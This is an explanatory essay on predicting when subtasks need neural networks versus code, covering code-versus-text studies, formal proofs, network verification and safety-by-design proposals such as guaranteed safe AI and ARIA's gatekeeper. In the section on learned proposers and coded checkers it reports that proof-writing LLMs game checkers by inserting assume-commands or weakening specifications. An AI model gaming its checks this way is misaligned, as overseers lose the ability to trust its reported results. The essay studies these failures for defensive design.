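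*The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether ordinary code, without any AI, could perform each O*NET task unaided, and separately whether AI could. GPT-4o judged that AI could perform about 6,000 tasks, a third of the total. The paper compares these judgements only with older indices of automation, so their accuracy is unknown.

### Specifying and verifying

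In *Verifiability*, a blog post from November 2025, Karpathy proposes one test for forecasting the effect of computers on jobs and another for neural networks. A forecaster in 1980 should have asked whether a person could specify the procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping, while the test for neural networks now is whether a machine can verify the result. Karpathy expects fast progress on mathematics, programming and puzzles, and slower progress where the work needs context and common sense. For tasks that can't be scored automatically, a network has to imitate people or generalise from something else it has learned.

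The answer to both questions can be yes, as it is for sorting, so the questions alone don't determine which component to build. The obvious way to combine them is to ask first whether the subtask can be specified, and to use code whenever it can.

The three schemes give different results when applied to the prior-authorization workflow. None of their inventors rated these steps, so the table applies each scheme's criteria as literally as possible.

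| Step | Explicit rules? (Autor and colleagues) | Suited to machine learning? (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Automatic score for each attempt? (Karpathy) | Component used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the chart | No | Fairly, though the stakes are high | Only where doctors have labelled the charts | LLM |
| Check that values are plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Code |
| Apply the coverage rule | Yes | Yes, very | Yes, for all eight kinds of patient | Code |
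| Log the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Code |

The explicit-rules criterion classifies all four steps correctly. The questionnaire would probably rate the coverage rule above the chart, since the rule is routine, uses tidy inputs and has thousands of past decisions to learn from. Anyone who used that ranking to decide where to put a neural network would choose the coverage rule, the only step for which three lines of code are provably enough.

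Ranking the steps by verifiability gives the same odd order. Reading the chart is the hardest step to score automatically, yet it is the only one that uses a learned component. This is consistent with Karpathy, because the LLM learned to read from other text and the ability carried over to charts. But if a general model already handles the subject, a lack of automatic scoring is a poor reason to rule out a learned component.

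The scheme that sorts steps by their possible outputs would split the chart reading in two, since the diabetes diagnosis is yes or no while the A1c is an open-ended number. This split is useful for deciding how to check an answer, but it is misleading about difficulty, because numbers are usually easier to extract with code.

### Letting the model choose

An LLM with a programming tool makes a small version of the same decision for every question. It can reason in text, so that its weights produce the answer, or write and run a program. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, tested seven ways of steering this choice, with six LLMs and 14 tasks. The methods ranged from forbidding code to requiring it, and included OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which leaves the decision to the model. The team chose only tasks that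 a program can solve, including multiplication, logic puzzles and planning for robots.

No method was best on every task for any of the six models. With GPT-4o, requiring code raised the success rate on multiplication from 38% to 100%, but lowered it on questions about dates from 88% to 64%. Chen and colleagues give several reasons why code can do worse even on tasks it can solve. Some programs, such as those that plan how several robots should lift boxes together, are hard to get right, and one attempt went into an infinite loop. Having to answer in code also seems to restrict the model's reasoning about everyday matters such as dates.

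Sometimes the model writes a program that does no real computing. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 1, 4, 6 and 12, GPT-3.5 wrote a program that tried all the orders and operations. GPT-4o-mini guessed one equation after another and used code only to check the guesses. One of them was (12 − 6) × 4 + 1, which is 25. (One correct answer is 12 × (6 − 4) × 1.)

The larger model sometimes chose worse between text and code than the smaller ones. With Code Interpreter available, GPT-4o multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones in code, and got both right. It made mistakes on numbers in between, which it still multiplied in text although they were too long for that. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini switched to code earlier and got everything right. In the Game of 24, GPT-4o never used code, and both smaller models beat it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to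 overconfidence, which is plausible, since a model that is better at arithmetic without code has more reason to answer in text.

In another method, the LLM first rated its confidence in solving the task with code and with text, then used whichever it had rated higher. Each score below is the average over tasks of the method's result divided by the best result any method achieved on that task with the same model. The o1-preview figures cover only five tasks.

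| LLM | Always text | Always code | Follows its own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 80.3 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 77.4 | 76.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.3 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| o1-preview | 81.9 | 93.3 | 75.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 72.0 | 74.7 | 69.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.0 | 69.2 | 49.0 |
| Average | 73.9 | 77.2 | 69.4 |

On average, following the forecast was worse than always writing code, and even worse than never writing any. GPT-4o was the only model whose forecasts helped. The best method overall, with an average of 79.5, skipped the forecast and had the LLM answer both with and without code, then combine the two answers.

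### Training a model to choose

The same group then trained a small model to make the choice. *CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used 37 tasks, 28 for training and nine held out from training. In the simplest version, a model with eight billion weights took each question and made a single choice between code and text for GPT-4o to use. This version scored 72.1 on the nine held-out tasks, compared with 63.2 for always using code and 37.9 for always using text.

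This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn to predict the better method for unfamiliar tasks, but the gain can't all come from prediction. Based on the published success rates, using the better of the two methods for each task would have scored only 67.0. The trained model could beat that by choosing separately for each question within a task. But on a chess puzzle about placing eight queens, GPT-4o solved none of the questions with text and 35% with code, yet it solved 52% when the trained model chose the method. Better choices alone could not have raised the score above 35%, so GPT-4o must have written better programs when the trained model was choosing, or been lucky.

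The full CodeSteer system scored 81.3 on the new tasks. It reviews each answer and can ask for another attempt, for example by switching from text to code or requiring a program that actually performs a search. One component has GPT-4o write code to check its own answer, and without it the score fell to 64.2. Much of CodeSteer's success therefore comes from detecting failed attempts rather than predicting them in advance.

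*R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained the answering model itself on 107 tasks and tested it on 37 others. Before training, a model with 14 billion weights scored 44.1% when it answered in text and 44.4% when it was free to use code, so access to code made almost no difference. After training, it scored 72.4%. This approach also depends on feedback. In one example, the model's program for rearranging stacks of blocks ran out of time, and the model replaced it with a faster search. According to the paper, it is often hard to predict whether text or code will work better, because that depends on the task, its complexity and the model.

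Before training, the effect of code depended heavily on the type of task. Always using code raised the score from 22.3% to 53.1% on puzzles that the team had chosen because they were symbolic, but slightly lowered it on the other two sets of tasks. A forecaster who knew only which set a question came from could have predicted fairly well whether code would help.

### Models in 2026

It is now easy to predict that plainly algorithmic tasks are better handled by code. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave six LLMs 1,113 problems of 40 kinds, such as sorting and finding paths through networks. The models solved 17.2% by reasoning in text, 17.4% by writing a program and working out its output themselves, and 48.8% when Python ran the same programs. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from running the code rather than from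 writing the steps as code. In 33.1% of cases, Python produced the right answer where the model's own simulation was wrong, while the reverse happened in 1.6%.

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent LLMs on 323 more realistic jobs in simulated versions of a game, a music app and a meeting planner. Without code, the best model succeeded in 73.8% of its attempts, but every model succeeded in all three attempts on fewer than 60% of the jobs. Letting the models write and run code improved their accuracy, but they still got fewer than 70% of the jobs right all three times.

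*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) finds that GPT-5.5 both uses tools it doesn't need and fails to use ones it does need. Several models used a calculator for nearly every sum, including sums they could do without one and sums where using it made the result worse. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that models similarly overuse Python in mathematics. The typical mistake has apparently changed since 2024, when GPT-4o used code too rarely.

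LLMs may already contain the information needed to decide better when to call a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained a linear model to predict from an LLM's internal activity whether a question needs a tool. Using the prediction to write the start of the LLM's reply gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than asking the LLM to reason first about whether it needed a tool. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also found that models often represent the need for a tool internally but don't call one.

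These experiments all test whether one model should use code for one question. A designer wants to know whether a single program can handle every future input to a subtask, and the answer may differ. All 14 tasks in the 2024 study can be coded by hand, even though some of GPT-4o's programs failed. The experiments measure how well a model predicts its own success at programming, which is relevant only if the same model will write the component.

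### What a fair test needs

None of these attempts shows how well anyone can predict which subtasks need learned components. A test that showed this would have to meet five conditions.

Before anyone builds anything, each forecaster records a probability that the subtask will be hard to code by hand. The forecast has to include its conditions, as in the invoice example, or people will argue afterwards about what it meant.

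The coded and learned versions get the same money and time, including the time for labelling examples. Letting the same LLM help with both is fair, since both then benefit from its training. The comparison would be worth repeating with ten times the budget, because the results for ARC puzzles depended heavily on the search budget.

Famous cases such as speech and chess can't serve as held-out tests of the predictors, because people chose the predictors after seeing how those cases turned out, and LLMs were trained on text about them. A random sample of steps from working systems would be a better test, and would include routine steps that nobody writes papers about.

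A test of these forecasts needs an accuracy margin fixed in advance. On the Italian liver-cancer reports, hand-written patterns scored 0.87 for numbers and an LLM scored 0.90. That difference is large enough to count against hand-coding if the margin is 0.02, but not if it is 0.05, so someone who sets the margin afterwards can make either forecast look correct. The test also needs a minimum accuracy for the job, in case neither version is usable.

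Forecasts like these are usually scored with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability that a subtask will resist hand-coding and *o* is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. For the four insurance steps, a forecaster who gave 0.9 for reading the chart and 0.05 for each of the others would score 0.004. A forecaster who knew only that one step in four needs a model, and gave 0.25 for each, would score 0.19.

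A crude rule that assigns raw text, images and sound to learned components and everything else to code also gets all four steps in that example right, so a forecaster can easily look good on it. A more elaborate scheme is worth having only if it beats this rule, and the best tests are cases where the rule is doubtful, such as judging chess positions or extracting blood sodium from a note.

CodeSteer's one-step chooser comes closest to meeting the conditions. It chose before GPT-4o answered, GPT-4o did the work either way, and the nine test tasks were new to the chooser. But there was no threshold, and the paper reports how many questions the combined system solved, not how often the choice was right. Nine tasks are also too few to measure accuracy precisely. A forecaster who was right about seven of nine could have a true success rate anywhere from 40% to 97%, while 80 right out of 100 would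 narrow the range to about 71% to 87%.

A test of that size is affordable now that LLM agents can build both versions of a small subtask in hours. Most of the cost would probably come from paying people to label fresh test cases.

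## What can be proved about code and about learned components

Even when code can do a subtask, it may not be possible to prove the code correct. A proof needs a specification to compare the code with, and many useful programs don't have one. Stockfish's old chess evaluation was readable code, but it had no such specification because nobody could state the right score for each position without searching the game to its end. The patterns for liver-cancer reports have a similar problem, since no document lists every wording that means the cancer has spread. Yet engineers have proved useful facts about some neural networks, including a set that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. A forecaster therefore has to predict separately whether people can code a subtask and whether they can verify the result.

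### How a proof works

A specification of sorting needs both of the conditions that Arnania and colleagues give, that the output is ordered and that it is a rearrangement of the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets only the first condition, and one that returns its input unchanged meets only the second. Requiring an ordered list of the right length isn't enough either, because a program could overwrite every item with the smallest one. Formally, "rearrangement" means that each item occurs as often in the output as in the input, so if the input has two 3s, the output must also have two.

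Insertion sort is a simple program that meets this specification. It takes the items one at a time and moves each to the left past any larger ones. The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that is true after every round of a loop. Here the invariant is that after *k* rounds the first *k* items are in order and the whole list is a rearrangement of the original.

1. Before the first round, *k* is 0. No items are out of order yet and the list hasn't changed, so the invariant holds.
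2. Suppose it holds after *k* rounds. The next round swaps item *k* + 1 with its left neighbour until that neighbour is no larger. Swaps never add or remove items, so the list is still a rearrangement. The first *k* items were already in order, so everything the new item passed is larger than it, and everything still to its left is no larger. The first *k* + 1 items are now in order.
3. An item can move left at most *k* places, and a list of *n* items takes *n* rounds, so the program always stops.
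4. After *n* rounds, the invariant covers the whole list, which is what the specification requires.

These four steps cover every possible list. People make mistakes in such arguments, so they write them in a formal language and have a computer check them. In Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a tool for the language Rust, the programmer writes the specification and the invariants next to the code, and an automatic solver fills in the rest of the proof. In Lean and Isabelle, the author writes the proof itself, and a small program called a kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. Someone relying on the result then has to trust the kernel and read the specification, but can skip the proof.

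### The falling cost of proofs

Until recently, proving real software correct took a great deal of work. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the proof covers 7,500 lines of C and is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. The project took about 25 person-years, including research on new tools. The proof left out the assembly code and 1,200 lines of startup code.

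According to 2009 slides from NICTA, the Australian institute where the group then worked, testing found 16 bugs and verification found about 460. Of the bugs found by verification, 160 were in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. So roughly a third of the bugs were in the statement of what the program should do.

CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy, comes with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. By 2009 it consisted of about 42,000 lines of Coq, a proof language, and had taken about three person-years of work. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested compilers on millions of randomly generated programs and found bugs in every one they tried. The few bugs they found in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover, which is good evidence that such proofs work in practice.

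LLMs have since made proofs much easier to produce. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) tested how well nine LLMs could write code and prove that it meets a given formal specification. Most tasks needed under 100 lines, and an LLM usually got five attempts, with the checker's error messages after each. Together, the nine solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded. The best single LLM in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively.

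Specification length was the weakest of three predictors of success that the team examined. This agrees with the history of XCON, which worked despite its thousands of rules. Solution length was a clearer predictor, as longer programs failed more often.

A year later, LLMs were much better at this. VeriContest is a May 2026 benchmark of about a thousand programming-contest problems in Rust. With one attempt at each task, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the description for 92% of the problems, a correct specification for 48%, and an acceptable proof for 14%. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu et al., 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

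One of these problems is to reverse the digits of a whole number and return 0 if the result is too large for 32 bits. The program keeps two numbers, the digits still to process and the digits reversed so far. For 123, they go from 123 and 0 to 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, then 0 and 321. Opus had to find an invariant for this loop. The one it chose is that neither number is negative and that finishing the reversal from the current pair always gives the right answer. The benchmark's proof, which Opus could not see during the task, uses nearly the same invariant.

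The better model probably explains much of the jump from 14% to 100%, but the test conditions also contributed. Opus wrote its proofs in Lean instead of Verus, could test drafts as often as it liked, and had up to 40 official checks per theorem. When the team went back to the benchmark's Verus protocol, Opus still failed on only one of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. Each theorem is about a Lean translation of the Rust program, so there is also a small risk that the two behave differently. The team ran the Lean versions of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases, and all the outputs matched.

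Large programs are still harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing the code and proofs for 43 software libraries with many interdependent parts and 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent completed 27 libraries. Most of the unsolved libraries had specifications about how their different parts fit together. The agents tried to prove each specification separately, but they needed to build up a shared set of intermediate results. *AxDafny* (June 2026) describes a system that also had trouble with difficult problems, and reports that it produced verified programs for 28% of the hardest contest problems in its test.

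| Test | What the AI wrote | Language | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, September 2025 | Code and proofs, mostly short functions | Dafny | 82% by any of nine models |
| Same | Same | Verus | 44% by any of nine models |
| Same | Same | Lean | 27% by any of nine models |
| *AxDafny*, June 2026 | Code and proofs, hard contest problems | Dafny | 28% |
| Ye and colleagues, August 2026 | Code and proofs, whole libraries | Lean | 27 of 43 (63%) |
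| Serbanuta and colleagues, October 2026 | Proofs for existing contest programs | Lean | All 1,007 problems |

The tests differ too much in difficulty for the rows to show a trend. Still, for a short program with a clear specification, the effort a proof takes is no longer a good reason to skip it.

### Proofs of the wrong thing

As proofs become easier to produce, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from specifications. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the solutions that had passed and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% translated the original task poorly. In the extreme case, a specification requires only that "true" be true, so every program satisfies it.

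Two newer projects have added defences. The system in *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) checks each program with the Dafny verifier and also runs it on the examples in the problem description. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a formal proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that the reference code is wrong. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

These defences can't find a requirement that nobody stated. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured the damage that one missing rule can do. As in the work on Code World Models, a search program plans its moves with a simulator that an LLM wrote. "Verified" in the paper's title means that the simulator correctly predicted every move in a sample of games played at random, which is much weaker than a proof.

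The game was a small relative of chess on a 5-by-5 board, in which a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Aguilar Martín added a tie-break: if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the side with more pieces wins. This rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent programs, which tend to last longer. If a rule decides a fraction *r* of random games, the probability that a sample of *N* random games includes none decided by that rule is (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>. For the tie-break and 40 games, that is 0.975<sup>40</sup>, or about 36%.

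To isolate the effect of the tie-break rule, he first used a hand-written simulator that lacked the rule but was otherwise perfect. Over 2,400 games against an opponent with the full rules, a player using this simulator scored 0.404, counting a draw as half a win. A player with the full rules scored 0.495 in the same setting. The difference was 0.091 (95% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.117).

He then had GPT-5.4-mini write 20 simulators from rules that deliberately left out the tie-break. Nine passed the test, and players using them scored 0.345, 0.154 below the fair baseline. The test rejected all ten simulators whose sample included a game decided by the tie-break. When he gave the LLM the complete rules, all 20 simulators passed, and players using them scored 0.471.

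A simulator without the tie-break was right about more than 98% of the positions that the search visited, but the few it got wrong decided many games. The Occam bound doesn't apply here, because a good player reaches positions that random play rarely reaches.

About 180 random games would have reduced the chance of missing the rule to 1%, but that would only have led to more rejections. When Aguilar Martín gave the LLM 54 real examples of the tie-break, it still didn't work out the rule. A larger version of GPT-5.4 didn't either. He tried each repair only once, and current models may do better. A formal proof wouldn't have helped, because the simulators could match the incomplete rules exactly.

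An easy remedy is to test the program on the kind of input it will receive in use. In another game, designed to have a fault that random play almost never reveals, 2,000 random games exposed no errors. Replacing one of them with a game by a competent player exposed four errors. A complete check is possible for very small games, as it was for the eight kinds of insurance patient. Aguilar Martín compared a simulator of tic-tac-toe with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play.

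### Pedestrians and aircraft

For many perceptual subtasks, nobody knows how to write the specification, whereas a rule missing from a game can be added once someone notices. The computer scientists Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry described this problem with perception in their 2016 paper *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. To prove that a network finds every pedestrian in a camera image, one would need a formal statement of which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and no such statement exists. Anyone who could write one could probably turn it into a detector and use that instead of the network.

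One suggestion is to specify the whole system instead, for example by requiring that a car keep a minimum distance from every object around it. People can write this requirement down, as Mobileye did for the distance to the car in front, and doing so helps engineers work out which perceptual errors matter.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* as 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible instructions, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict", and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

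With inputs like these, engineers can write down the properties they want. One is that if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. "Straight ahead" is a range of angles. Guy Katz and colleagues published the first proofs of such properties in 2017.

An earlier version of ACAS Xu looked up its advice in a table of over two gigabytes, which was too large for the aircraft's hardware, so engineers trained networks to imitate the table in a few megabytes. They used networks to save memory, not to resolve perceptual ambiguity. The case is similar to Stockfish's evaluation, and it suggests that a learned component is easiest to verify when people chose it to save memory or time, because its inputs already have clear meanings. The competition uses only ten properties of ACAS Xu, which leave many situations uncovered, so the proofs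 rule out certain bad instructions but don't show that the advice is always good.

### How to prove something about a network

Ordinary networks are in one respect easier to analyse than code, because they have no loops and so need no loop invariants. The most common type of neuron adds up its inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. For example, a tiny network might have one input *x* between −1 and 2, two neurons *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, *x* − 1), and the output *a* − *b*. The task is to prove that the output is never negative.

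1. The verifier works out the range of each neuron. *a* lies between 0 and 2, and *b* between 0 and 1. The output therefore lies between −1 and 2, which doesn't settle the question. The bound of −1 is too pessimistic because it combines the smallest *a* with the largest *b*, and these never occur for the same *x*.
2. The verifier splits the problem at *x* = 1, where *b* stops being zero. Below 1, *b* is 0 and *a* is at least 0, so the output can't be negative. Above 1, *a* is at least 1 and *b* is at most 1, so it can't be negative there either.

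This proves the property for infinitely many values of *x*. However, every neuron that could be either zero or positive may require another split, which can double the number of cases. The best verifiers use tighter bounds than these and choose their splits carefully, but the problem still gets much harder as networks grow.

In the main part of the 2026 competition, the best tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The rate for a typical network would be far lower, because researchers propose problems they think some tool might solve within minutes. The largest network had 138 million weights, and some of its problems allow only a single pixel of the image to change. Most of the networks had fewer than ten million weights, whereas LLMs have billions.

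Many of the image problems are about robustness. Nobody can define what a picture of a dog is, so researchers start from one picture that a person has labelled and try to prove that no small change to its pixels alters the network's answer. The proof does not cover new pictures of dogs. The changes can also be tiny. In one set of problems, a robot's camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre.

Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. One benchmark uses networks trained to make robustness provable, on small pictures in ten categories. One of these networks classifies 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and its robustness is provable for 66.0% when each colour value may change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures for a similar network are 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of these pictures correctly, so developers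 who want such proofs currently have to give up a lot of accuracy.

Another set of problems uses a second network to supply the missing specification. This network generates road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier tries to prove that the first network estimates the distance correctly for every scene the second can produce. The proof covers only generated scenes, and nobody can prove that these include everything a real camera might record.

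Proofs about networks are also less trustworthy than proofs in Lean, because they depend on large verification programs that can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported verdicts from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. They counted none from the close runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers had Claude write over two months. Many of the tools also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but real networks round at every step, so a verdict can be wrong when an output is extremely close to the limit. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

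### A learned proposer and a coded checker

A developer who can neither write code for a subtask nor verify a network that does it may still be able to write a small program that accepts or rejects each of the network's answers. Only that program then has to be correct.

AI-written proofs already work this way. Serbanuta and colleagues repeated their experiment with a cheaper LLM, GPT-6 Luna, which tried all 1,325 theorems first and failed on 179. The failures wasted time and money but put no false theorem into the results, because Lean's kernel rejected every faulty proof. Opus then proved the remaining 179. The whole run had a recorded cost of $643, about a third of the cost with Opus alone.

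The arrangement works when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Suppose a university has to fit 40 exams into ten time slots so that no student has two at once. There are 10<sup>40</sup> possible timetables, but checking one takes at most 780 comparisons, one for each pair of exams. A few lines of code can do this, and a programmer could prove them correct in an afternoon. The check is the same whether the timetable came from a neural network, a search program or an administrator.

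Passing the check doesn't show that a timetable is the best one available, and the network's failure to find a valid timetable doesn't prove that none exists. Network verification has the same asymmetry. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking that there are no counterexamples is much harder.

The proposer must also be unable to tamper with the check. LLMs that write proofs can take obvious shortcuts, such as inserting a command that tells the checker to assume what it should prove, or rewriting the specification so that any program satisfies it. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen for such tricks, some of which they discovered during their experiments. Serbanuta and colleagues accepted a proof only if its theorem matched the original character for character. Ye and colleagues copied the agent's work into a fresh version of the project before grading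 it.

Some answers come with no evidence that code could check. A chess program can easily verify that a proposed move is legal, as the programs in *AutoHarness* did, but legal moves are often bad. Showing that a move is the best one generally requires searching the replies to it and to every alternative, which is the computation the network was supposed to replace. Test games measure a program's average strength but can't guarantee that any single move is good.

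Forced checkmates are an exception. A network that labels a move as forcing checkmate by the third move can also supply an answer to each possible reply. With about 30 replies at each of the opponent's two turns, there are around 900 lines of play, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. So whether a checker is possible can depend on the claim being checked as well as on the subtask.

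Perception mostly lacks such evidence. A program that could check the statement "there is no pedestrian in this picture" would itself have to recognise pedestrians. The insurance workflow could include a partial check. It could require the LLM to quote the sentence in the chart on which it bases each answer, and code could confirm that the chart contains that sentence. This would catch invented evidence but not a misreading, such as taking "discussed stopping metformin" to mean that the patient had tried the drug without success.

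## Whether the boundary can guide the design of safer systems

A small trusted checker can make one learned component safer to use. Several researchers have proposed designing whole AI systems in a similar way, with as much as possible in readable code rather than learned weights. How much safety this design can add depends on which subtasks code can handle well enough.

### What the proposals leave to learned components

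*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that very capable AI could be a large collection of services, such as translation or engineering design, each developed for a bounded task, and doesn't have to be a single agent pursuing goals. Drexler accepts that the algorithms inside a service may remain opaque. People would control a service by limiting the information and resources it receives, so the explicit part of the design is the division into services and the limits on each one.

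In a 2023 post, *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, the researcher Joar Skalse suggests having an LLM write a readable program that chooses chess moves, so that the finished system contains no learned components. A weak chess player can't check a move the way a mathematician can check a proof, without trusting whoever produced it. But people could trust the program's moves because they understand the program, even if they trust neither the LLM nor their own chess ability.

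Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro added formal proof in *Provably Safe Systems*, also from 2023. In their plan, AI discovers an algorithm, perhaps by training a network and extracting what it has learned. The AI then writes the algorithm as code, with a proof that the code meets a specification. A small checker rejects any code without a valid proof. Tegmark later took part in the MIPS experiment, which carried out the extraction step for very small networks.

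In 2024 the two researchers behind the flower prototype proposed building AI the way programmers maintain ordinary software. LLMs would suggest changes to readable code, and people and automated tests would review each change before accepting it. The first versions would use small networks for narrow jobs, and code would gradually replace the networks.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, allows the AI itself to be a neural network if someone can produce a proof that it meets a safety specification. The specification states which effects are acceptable, and a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier then checks the proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model.

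| Proposal | What has to be explicit | What may stay learned |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | The division into services and the limits on each | Any service |
| Skalse | The finished program | The LLM that writes it |
| Tegmark and Omohundro | The finished program, its specification and its proof | The networks that find algorithms and proofs |
| Plain-code proposal of 2024 | Nearly everything | Small networks for narrow jobs, at least at first |
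| Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues | World model, specification and verifier | The system that acts |

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on the last of these ideas, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. The programme's three parts were mathematical tools, machine learning and real-world applications.

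In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to expect general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. His successor, Ammann, published a revised plan in May 2026, and reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million moved to the mathematical tools and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now helps AI agents produce verified software, starting with cybersecurity. Its emphasis has shifted from using proofs to contain powerful AI to using AI to make other systems more secure.

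### The shared argument

The proposals differ a good deal, but the case for using the boundary to design safer systems needs four premises:

1. Designers can predict the boundary well enough to plan by it.
2. The coded part earns more assurance than weights would.
3. The code confines the risk, so that it doesn't simply stay in the learned remainder.
4. The loss of performance is acceptable to the people who build and use the system.

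If any one of these conditions fails, the case for a particular system fails too. For example, proving the code correct does very little for safety if all the danger is in the neural network beside it.

### Forecasts good enough to plan by

Designers can predict with some confidence whether code will be enough for clear-cut subtasks, but not for those that involve loosely worded text or vague concepts. Planning may not require much better forecasts, because the two possible mistakes have different consequences. A designer who wrongly expects code to be enough usually finds out during testing and loses a few days. The opposite mistake produces a system that works, so nobody has a reason to notice that a few lines of code could have replaced part of it. It therefore makes sense to try writing code when the attempt takes little effort, even if the forecast is unfavourable.

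AI agents that operate a computer through its screen normally look at the screen after every click and let a model choose the next one. Experts have mistakenly thought this unavoidable because screens vary so much. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) instead had an LLM write a complete program before seeing the screen. The program could call a separate model to find a button or answer a question such as "is the browser already open?", and it contained a branch for each likely answer.

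With general instructions, this approach solved 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts. The team then told the LLM to write programs that observe the screen and verify their assumptions before acting, with fallbacks for common problems, and the approach solved 35. Someone who saw only the first result would have concluded that a model watching the screen has to decide the order of actions.

Forecasts also go out of date. ARIA's machine-learning plan lasted less than two years because every leading model of the previous twelve months had exceeded Dalrymple's expectations. That forecast was about models, but forecasts of the boundary depend on the same progress. If a design has fixed interfaces between its subtasks, engineers can correct for a wrong forecast by replacing one component without changing the others.

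### How much assurance code earns

Skalse illustrates the second premise with medical advice. An LLM might write an expert system, and people might then verify that no input makes it recommend homeopathy. They probably could, but the guarantee wouldn't depend on the program being readable. If a system can only choose from a fixed list of treatments that excludes homeopathy, it can't recommend homeopathy, whether rules or a neural network make the choice. Skalse also wants the advice to be truthful and unbiased, which restricting the list of treatments can't guarantee.

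One objection to the plain-code proposal is that millions of lines of rules may be no easier to understand than weights. The proposal estimates that a person who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would know about 10 million. At ten lines of code each, that makes 100 million lines, which the proposal compares to the size of Apple's macOS as a sign that the project is feasible. But a reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour would need about 250 working years to read them all. A large company could divide the job among many reviewers, but none of them would know how all the rules interact. One commenter on Skalse's post expects piles of ad-hoc rules to break on unusual cases and doubts that they would be more robust than a trained model.

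Length matters less when a tool can check a stated property. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check plans that an LLM has written in a restricted form of Python. In one of their examples, a computer-security team has a policy that nobody may cut a machine off from the network without approval. The check works as follows:

1. A program translates the plan into a finite set of states and the possible steps between them.
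2. It labels the states with relevant facts, such as which actions have already happened and which values came from an untrusted source.
3. A standard tool called a model checker explores every path through the states.
4. If a path leads to cutting off a machine without approval, the checker returns that path, and the LLM uses it to repair the plan.

All this checking happens before the plan runs. The method treats every loop as one that might run any number of times, so it accounts for every possible repetition but sometimes rejects a safe plan. An ordinary agent decides each action as it goes, so it has no complete plan to check.

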